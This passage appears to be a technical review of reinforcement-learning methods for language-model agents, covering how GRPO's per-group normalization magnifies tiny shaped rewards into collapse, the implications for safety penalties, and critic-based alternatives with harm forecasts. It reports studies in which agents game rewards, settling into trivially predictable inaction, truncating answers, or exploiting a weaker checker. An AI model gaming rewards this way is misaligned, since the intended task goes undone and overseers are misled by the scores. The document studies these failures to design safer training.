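Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a small step reward on ALFWorld, a household text game. The agent received 10 for success and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. At each step it also predicted simple features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a fixed rule scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. These rewards could therefore total at most 0.1 over an attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

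It still destroyed the agent. A four-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34.4 per cent after 25 training steps and fell to zero by step 85. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters reached zero at steps 30 and 65. Prediction accuracy meanwhile rose to 100 per cent, because the agents had settled into behaviour whose results were easy to predict. The smallest model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time. (The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not simply stay in a dark room.)

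The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover Wang's prediction reward, even before normalization. The reward resembles this kind of shaping, but a potential has to depend on the state alone, and the score depends on the agent's own prediction.

The program pooled up to 200 step scores from all four attempts before normalizing them. In groups of failures, advantages reached 7.3 at a weight of 0.01, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.2 at 0.1, and all three runs collapsed. As success became rarer, more groups consisted entirely of failures, so the prediction reward controlled more of the training, which made success rarer still. The share of all-failure groups rose to 100 per cent in the runs where it was recorded.

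To isolate the cause, Wang changed one setting so that the program still subtracted the group's mean but no longer divided by its standard deviation. The table shows success rates averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Method | With prediction reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GRPO, mean only | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 0.0% | not run |
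| RLOO | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| PPO with a critic | 37.5% | not run |

REINFORCE++ also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over the whole batch. Only the two methods that divide by a group's own standard deviation collapsed. Most of these results come from single runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Wang also used only one family of models and a quarter of the usual training budget. But the gap between the methods that collapsed and those that didn't is too large to be noise, and it appeared again on WebShop, the simulated shop, where the success rate was 1.0 per cent with division by the group's standard deviation and 59.4 per cent without it.

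WebShop gives partial credit, so task rewards within a group are rarely all equal. The collapse there suggests that the rewards only need to be close together for a collapse to occur.

The switch to mean-only advantages has to come early. When Wang made it after an agent had collapsed, the agent failed every check for the next 50 training steps.

Random rewards with the same variance as the prediction reward lowered success to 23.4 per cent rather than zero. Magnified noise is therefore harmful on its own, but a complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to obtain.

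### Filtering by outcome or by total score

DAPO's filter removes groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, which should also remove the groups where magnification is worst. Whether it does depends on a setting, as Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, showed. ("Safety" in the title refers to the stability of training. The experiments do not measure harm.)

Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems, with groups of five and the reward

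$$r = \text{outcome} - \lambda \cdot \min(\text{length}/512,\ 1),$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and the length is in characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest scores highest. The idea came from a real search agent whose answers had shrunk from about 24 characters to 7 under a similar reward.

The verl training library lets a developer choose which number the filter uses. If it uses the outcome, five wrong answers count as identical and the filter drops the group. If it uses the total score, the answers' different lengths give them different scores, so the filter keeps the group and scaling turns the tiny differences into full-size advantages. The model's accuracy was about 0.715 before training. With λ = 0.3, its accuracy after 40 training steps was as follows:

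| Filter | GRPO | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 |
| By total score | 0.040 | 0.747 |
| By outcome | 0.754 | 0.738 |

In the GRPO runs that collapsed, final answers were only about 3 to 18 tokens long. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 led to the same collapse. On the MATH competition problems, a 7B model fell to zero with no filter or with the total-score filter. With mean-only advantages, these two runs reached 0.675 and 0.639, respectively.

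Yu explains the mean-only result with a group of wrong answers whose rewards run from −0.30 to −0.05. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which stretches them to about ±1.4. Without that division they span ±0.12, and a group with both right and wrong answers spans about ±0.7, so the difference between right and wrong answers dominates again.

Two other shaped rewards, one favouring long wrong answers and the other favouring wrong answers in the expected format, caused no collapse. Yu suggests that the danger depends on whether the shortcut damages the task, because cutting an answer short removes the solution while padding leaves it intact. The evidence for this is one run for each reward. Each GRPO figure in the table averages four runs, three of which used the same random seed. Nearly every other result in the paper, including the whole mean-only column, comes from a single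 run of 40 steps.

### Implications for safety penalties

Neither Wang nor Yu trained with a safety reward, so any lesson for safety is an inference. The arithmetic would still apply to a safety reward, because GRPO's formula is the same whatever the added number measures. Whether an agent would collapse is less certain and probably depends on the kind of penalty.

Continuous risk scores look the most dangerous. Suppose an external scorer gives every harmless command a risk between 0.01 and 0.02, and the developer subtracts these risks from the reward. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the one with the fewest commands will usually have the lowest total risk, and GRPO will strongly favour it. The agent could learn to do less and less, much as Yu's model learned to write less. Reducing the penalty's weight helps against ordinary inaction but would make no difference in these groups.

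Penalties for specific, rare actions carry less of this risk. Most groups contain no violation, so there is nothing to magnify, and an agent can usually avoid deleting a protected folder without giving up the task. Wang's penalty for invalid actions is the closest case that has been tested. Every ordinary GRPO run included it, divided by the same standard deviation, and none collapsed. But a low violation rate does not mean that a model is working. The smallest collapsed model completed no tasks, yet it took invalid actions only 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent for the healthy one.

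*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing this in safety training. Its model could consult a set of safety rules before answering, and a penalty of only 0.1 for consulting them sharply reduced how often it did so. This would be expected if the scaling magnified the penalty, because about 99 per cent of the model's answers were safe and most groups would have tied on safety. The experiment did not remove the division, so other explanations remain possible.

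### What each remedy does to a rare penalty

A good remedy should shrink trivial reward differences without shrinking the penalty for a disaster. Besides the remedies Wang and Yu tested, a developer can set a minimum for the standard deviation. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does this while training an agent that already succeeds most of the time to be more efficient. Its minimum is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is a high success rate chosen in advance. For p = 0.8, the minimum is 0.4.

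The table shows eight attempts with the same task reward. In the second column, a scorer gives four of them −0.01 and the other four −0.02. In the last two columns, one attempt breaks a rule and gets a penalty, which is 1 in one column and 100 in the other, while the other seven attempts get 0.

| Method | Trivial differences | Violator, penalty 1 | Violator, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
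| Mean only | ±0.005 | −0.88 | −87.5 |
| Separate channels, safety weight w | ±w | −2.65w | −2.65w |
| GRPO with a floor of 0.4 | ±0.0125 | −2.19 | −2.65 |
| Dropping groups with equal outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Mean-only advantages* shrink trivial differences and keep the violator's advantage in proportion to the penalty, whereas with the floor, a penalty of 100 counts for only about a fifth more than a penalty of 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division makes the advantage of a single odd result nearly 3 times smaller in a group of 8, and up to 10 times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. The developer therefore has to choose the penalty carefully. A penalty of 0.1 would give the violator an advantage of only −0.09, which ordinary differences in task success would outweigh, while a penalty of 100 could overwhelm everything else in the batch.

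Within-group scaling can also weaken corrections that are made large because they are rare. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) checked a small share of answers strictly and gave those corrections extra weight to make up for the unchecked answers. In a single run, the rate at which the model exploited the weaker checker settled at 0.82 per cent without the scaling and 19.06 per cent with it.

*Separate channels* keep a sparse reward from getting lost among denser ones. *SafeCRS* (2026) uses them in a recommender system, where the denser signals include a safety penalty for items unsuitable for a particular user. But when the rewards in a channel differ only trivially, scaling still stretches those differences to the channel's full weight. In Wang's final test on 140 games, two runs with a separate prediction channel succeeded 27.9 and 32.1 per cent of the time, while the matching runs without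 the prediction reward reached 42.9 and 40.7 per cent. The mean-only run with the prediction reward reached 52.9 per cent. RLVP's separate step channel did not stop its agents from acting, perhaps because its signals came from specific rules. SafeCRS takes the standard deviation over the batch instead of a single group, which should also reduce the problem, as REINFORCE++ did in Wang's test.

*Dropping groups* stops the magnification but also discards examples of real harm. An attempt that loses the database always fails the disk task's final check. If the agent succeeds in a tenth of attempts, the other seven attempts in its group all fail 48 per cent of the time, so a filter that drops all-fail groups discards nearly half of these attempts. Yu's outcome filter also drops groups in which every attempt succeeds. On an easy task with a 95 per cent success rate, that would remove 70 per cent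 of the successful attempts that used the administrator account unnecessarily.

A developer could instead keep any group in which an attempt broke a rule, whatever the task results, and could still drop groups without a violation. The penalty would then keep its size if advantages were computed by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

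## When a learned critic is worth its cost, and whether safety returns with it

A developer can also avoid the problems of group comparison by training a critic again. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning results with GRPO, but that several newer methods with critics have since done well against GRPO. Long agent tasks are a large part of the reason, because each attempt takes a lot of compute and still ends in a single score. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training algorithms, so it's unclear how many of them use critics.

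### Batch size and reliance on the critic

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective for the policy, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. In the mathematics runs, a three-billion-parameter model answered in one turn. In the terminal runs, a four-billion-parameter model ran shell commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns, and the reward depended on hidden tests of the sandbox's final state. The remaining runs used two simulated control tasks small enough for the policy gradient to be measured almost exactly.

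The main variable was the batch size, the number of trajectories in each update. PPO's reliance on its critic also varied, through a λ that depends on the trajectory's length H:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

A small α means heavy reliance on the critic's forecasts, and a large α brings λ closer to 1. The table shows the average percentage score on two benchmarks of terminal tasks.

| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
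|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In the terminal experiments, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points, but the lead disappeared at 2,048 trajectories. In mathematics, GRPO caught up earlier, at 256 trajectories against PPO with α = 1.5 and at 1,024 against PPO with α = 0.5. GRPO was ahead of PPO with α = 0.1 from 1,024 trajectories onwards. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, while the mathematics results are averages of three runs.

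To explain the pattern, Wei and colleagues compare the direction of a batch's update with the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. If the two coincide, the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The alignment c is the cosine a method would reach with unlimited data, and a critic's errors lower it. The noise scale ν is the variance of one trajectory's update divided by the squared length of the average update. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above c.

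Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. With 128 trajectories, the cosines are 0.18 for GRPO and 0.36 for PPO. With 16,384, they are 0.90 and 0.79. The curves cross at about 5,700 trajectories. Longer tasks add noise, which moves the crossing to larger batches. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 when attempts grew from 5 to 200 actions. At 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 still led at the largest batch, 65,536 trajectories. Wei and colleagues note that earlier comparisons, including a 2025 study of GRPO in classical reinforcement-learning environments, also found PPO stronger on longer tasks.

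Much of the critic's benefit may come from its role as a baseline. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Whether a critic saves compute overall depends on how much compute it takes to sample each trajectory. In the terminal runs, sampling took about 80 per cent of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours. PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 trajectories per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute. Wei and colleagues conclude that neither method is uniformly better, and recommend choosing the batch size and how much to rely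 on the critic together.

### A full-size critic for terminal agents

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger terminal agent, Tencent's T1. It has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token, and can make more than 300 tool calls in one task. Its reward is the number of tests the finished work passes, divided by 20. The developers tried GRPO before settling on PPO with a critic as large as the policy.

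They give three reasons for the choice:

- A group whose members all score the same produces no update, and in any other group every token of an attempt shares one advantage.
- Repeated attempts at one task leave room for fewer tasks. With 512 attempts per update, PPO can cover 512 tasks, whereas GRPO with groups of 16 would cover 32.
- A group is complete only when its slowest attempt ends. The PPO run launched 560 attempts at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest.

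The cancellations save time but tend to remove the longest and hardest attempts from training. The argument about tied groups is also weaker for this reward than for a pass-or-fail reward, because two failed attempts can pass different numbers of tests. Yang and colleagues don't report how often groups tied.

Their direct evidence against GRPO is limited because they scored only two early checkpoints from that run. The model solved 51.7 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at both step 10 and step 20, and the reward fluctuated without a trend. Under PPO, the model rose from 49.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to 56.2 per cent by step 10, stayed between 55.1 and 57.3 per cent from step 20 to step 60, and reached 64.0 per cent at step 110. GRPO might have produced a similar late rise.

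### One forecast per turn

Most PPO implementations for language models treat each token as a separate action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this makes value estimation harder for agents. Within a response, each new state adds one token to the previous text, but between responses a block of tool output is added all at once. Their critic estimates value once per turn, after the tool output and before the agent's response, and the entire response gets a single advantage.

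They tested this on the simulated shop WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't always undo a push. The table shows average rewards, which are not comparable between the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
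| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop with long reasoning, three changes to GRPO failed to prevent the crash: not dividing by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, and including more distinct tasks in each batch. But GRPO doesn't always crash on WebShop. It completed two runs in this study, and the runs that Feng and colleagues used to evaluate GiGPO also finished. Where GRPO finished, the three methods scored within 0.03 of one another.

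A turn-level critic also makes λ easier to set, because an error's weight shrinks once per turn instead of once per token. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both λ and γ to be 1, whereas the turn-level version worked best with λ at 0.9 and γ at 0.99.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep a critic that forecasts at every token but calculate credit at both levels. Their method, MPO, adds up the one-step errors within each turn and applies GAE across turns, which gives an advantage $A_t^{\text{turn}}$. It then redistributes credit among the tokens of the turn:

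$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \beta\,\big(A_{t,i}^{\text{intra}} - \bar A_t^{\text{intra}}\big).$$

The intra-turn advantages come from GAE within the turn alone. Subtracting their mean keeps the average over the turn's tokens at $A_t^{\text{turn}}$. MPO also clips each update according to the change in probability of the whole turn.

The scores below are success rates in per cent on three search or question-answering benchmarks and one of office-style automation.

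| Benchmark | GRPO, 4B | PPO, 4B | MPO, 4B | GRPO, 30B | PPO, 30B | MPO, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| GAIA | 33.9 | 31.7 | 39.5 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 43.4 |
| HLE | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Automation Bench | 4.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 15.0 |

Ordinary PPO does far better than GRPO in automation, but results elsewhere are mixed, with GRPO ahead on GAIA and HLE for the smaller model. MPO does best throughout, but each method had only one run per model size, and Ren and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. Wei and colleagues warn that such comparisons usually use a single batch size, and in their own runs, which method did better could depend on the batch size.

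Other projects try to reduce the computing resources that critics need or use critics selectively. Wei and colleagues mention Asymmetric PPO, which uses small critics, and SAPO, in which the critic and policy share most of a network. EVPO chooses between a critic and a sampled baseline based on how well the critic predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The usual measure of a critic's accuracy is explained variance. For returns R and forecasts V it is

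$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a constant one scores 0. If the score is negative, subtracting the forecast adds noise to the advantages.

Developers said they dropped critics partly because their forecasts were unreliable, and recent measurements show that a critic's accuracy depends heavily on how it is trained before the policy's first update. When the T1 team started with an untrained critic, its explained variance was −33.6 at first and stayed negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. They trained the next critic for a full pass over a separate set of tasks before the policy's first update. Its explained variance never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

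These higher figures don't show that the critic can tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose attempts earn about 0.1 on half of the tasks and about 0.7 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each half. A critic that recognizes the kind of task and repeats the same forecast at every step would have an explained variance of 0.80. T1's reward makes this plausible, because the number of tests per task has a median of 4 but reaches about 35.

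Ren and colleagues measured how forecasts change within a trajectory. In one search agent's attempts, a median of 89.5 per cent of that variation was between turns rather than within them. This supports giving credit turn by turn, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts moved in the right direction.

A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. In the T1 team's trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, a faster learning rate for the critic raised its explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Wei and colleagues gave some critics, but not the policy, the reference answer and a solution to each mathematics problem. At the last token, these critics had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the others. The resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on validation problems. Near the start of a response, where the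 critic has to predict furthest ahead, the two kinds of critic were almost equally accurate.

### Measuring a forecast by resampling

A program can estimate the expected result at a step instead of training a network to predict it. VinePPO, a 2024 method for reasoning tasks, returns to intermediate points in a solution, lets the policy continue several times from each, and averages the rewards. The estimate is right on average and always matches the current policy. The method works well in mathematics because the state is only text, so the program can restart from any point by giving the model the text up to that point.

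For agents, the amount of computation rises quickly. In Wei and colleagues' work, attempts at terminal tasks averaged 26 to 30 turns. Running ten continuations from the end of each turn of a 28-turn attempt would take about 3,780 extra turns, 135 times as many as the attempt itself. Ten continuations are also too few to measure a small risk. If the probability of a disaster is 1 per cent, all ten will end safely about 90 per cent of the time.

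An agent's state also includes files, running programs and outside services, which must all be restored before each continuation. A sandbox can make this possible by saving a copy of the machine. On a live server, no program can take back an email or recover a lost database that has no backup. If ten continuations were run there from the point where the agent switches to the administrator account, about four would lose the real database.

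In a sandbox, resampling could still be used occasionally to check a harm forecast. If the critic gives 0.40 after the switch, 100 continuations would measure the true probability of harm to within about 0.05. This would directly test the kind of accuracy that explained variance can miss.

### A harm output on a reward critic

The critics in T1, Turn-PPO, MPO and the runs of Wei and colleagues all predict task reward, and none has a harm output. The cost critics in Safe RLHF and in the PPO-Lagrangian driving experiment are exceptions.

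A critic trained to predict task reward detects some dangers indirectly. In the disk task, its forecast should fall when the agent puts the database folder on a deletion list, although a low forecast could also mean that the disk will stay full. Harm that the tests don't cover has no effect on the forecast, so the forecast would stay high for an agent that deletes another user's files and then passes every test.

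Adding a harm output to an existing critic takes very little computation. The critic already turns each state into a list of a few thousand numbers, from which a final layer computes the reward forecast. A second final layer can compute a harm forecast from the same list, which avoids the extra full-size network that the PKU-Alignment program uses for its cost critic. The developer still has to record harm separately from reward and decide how to weigh the two.

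λ determines whether the new output can be used to assign blame to specific steps. The table applies these studies' settings to the earlier forecasts for the lost database and the near miss, assuming the five steps are equally long.

| Setting | Folder listing, disaster | Account switch, disaster | Account switch, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
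| MPO, λ = 0.8 per turn | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| T1, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Only α = 0.1 clearly separates the folder listing from the account switch. Wei and colleagues did not try α = 0.1 on terminal agents, and in mathematics GRPO overtook it when batches were large.

GAE runs separately for reward and cost, so a developer can use a different λ for each. The reward could keep λ = 1 while the cost used a lower value, if the harm forecasts were accurate enough.

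### Fitting a forecast to rare disasters

The analysis by Wei and colleagues suggests that rare harm is where a critic could help most. Let Y be 1 if an attempt ends in a disaster and 0 otherwise, let p be the disaster rate, and let u be the sum of the attempt's gradient terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Without a critic, the simplest update against harm is −Yu, with a noise scale of

$$\nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u\rVert^2 \mid Y = 1\big]}{p\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[u \mid Y = 1]\big\rVert^2} - 1.$$

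If disasters become ten times rarer but otherwise look the same, the noise scale rises about tenfold. In Wei and colleagues' model, if both methods' noise scales rise tenfold, so does the batch size at which GRPO catches up. A batch large enough for GRPO to catch up on task reward can therefore be far too small for it to catch up on harm.

But the critic has to learn from the same few disasters. The main T1 run took about 56,000 attempts to reach its best checkpoint. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 56 of those would be disasters, scattered among thousands of different tasks. One attempt at each of the 14,601 warm-up tasks would give the critic about 15 disasters before the policy started to change. Wei and colleagues pretrained their terminal critics on 16,000 attempts, which would include about 16 disasters at the same rate.

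Ordinary training also does little to make the network learn from rare disasters. If disasters occur 0.1% of the time, a harm output that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. A reward output that always predicts 0.5, on a task the agent solves half the time, has an error of 0.25. If the two outputs share a network and their errors have equal weight, training will mostly improve the reward forecast. A higher weight on harm would counter this, but it would also magnify each disaster's influence on the shared network.

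Explained variance would give little warning of failure. If 2.5 in 1,000 attempts include the account switch and 40 per cent of those end in a disaster, the best possible forecast just after the switch has an explained variance of only 0.40, because no forecast made then can identify which of those attempts will go wrong. A critic that had learned nothing about harm would score 0. A score of 0.40 would be mediocre for a reward critic, so a developer can't judge a harm output by the same standard.

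The warm-up stage is a natural place to add examples from test servers that provoke deletions. During training, the critic could also receive hidden information, such as the name of the folder that holds the database, much as Wei and colleagues' terminal critics received the grading tests and the target state. It would then need fewer disasters to learn that a deletion list containing that name is dangerous. This doesn't bias the baseline as long as the information doesn't depend on the agent's current action once the state is known. However, a critic that needs the folder's name can't serve as an alarm on a customer's server, where nobody has supplied the name.
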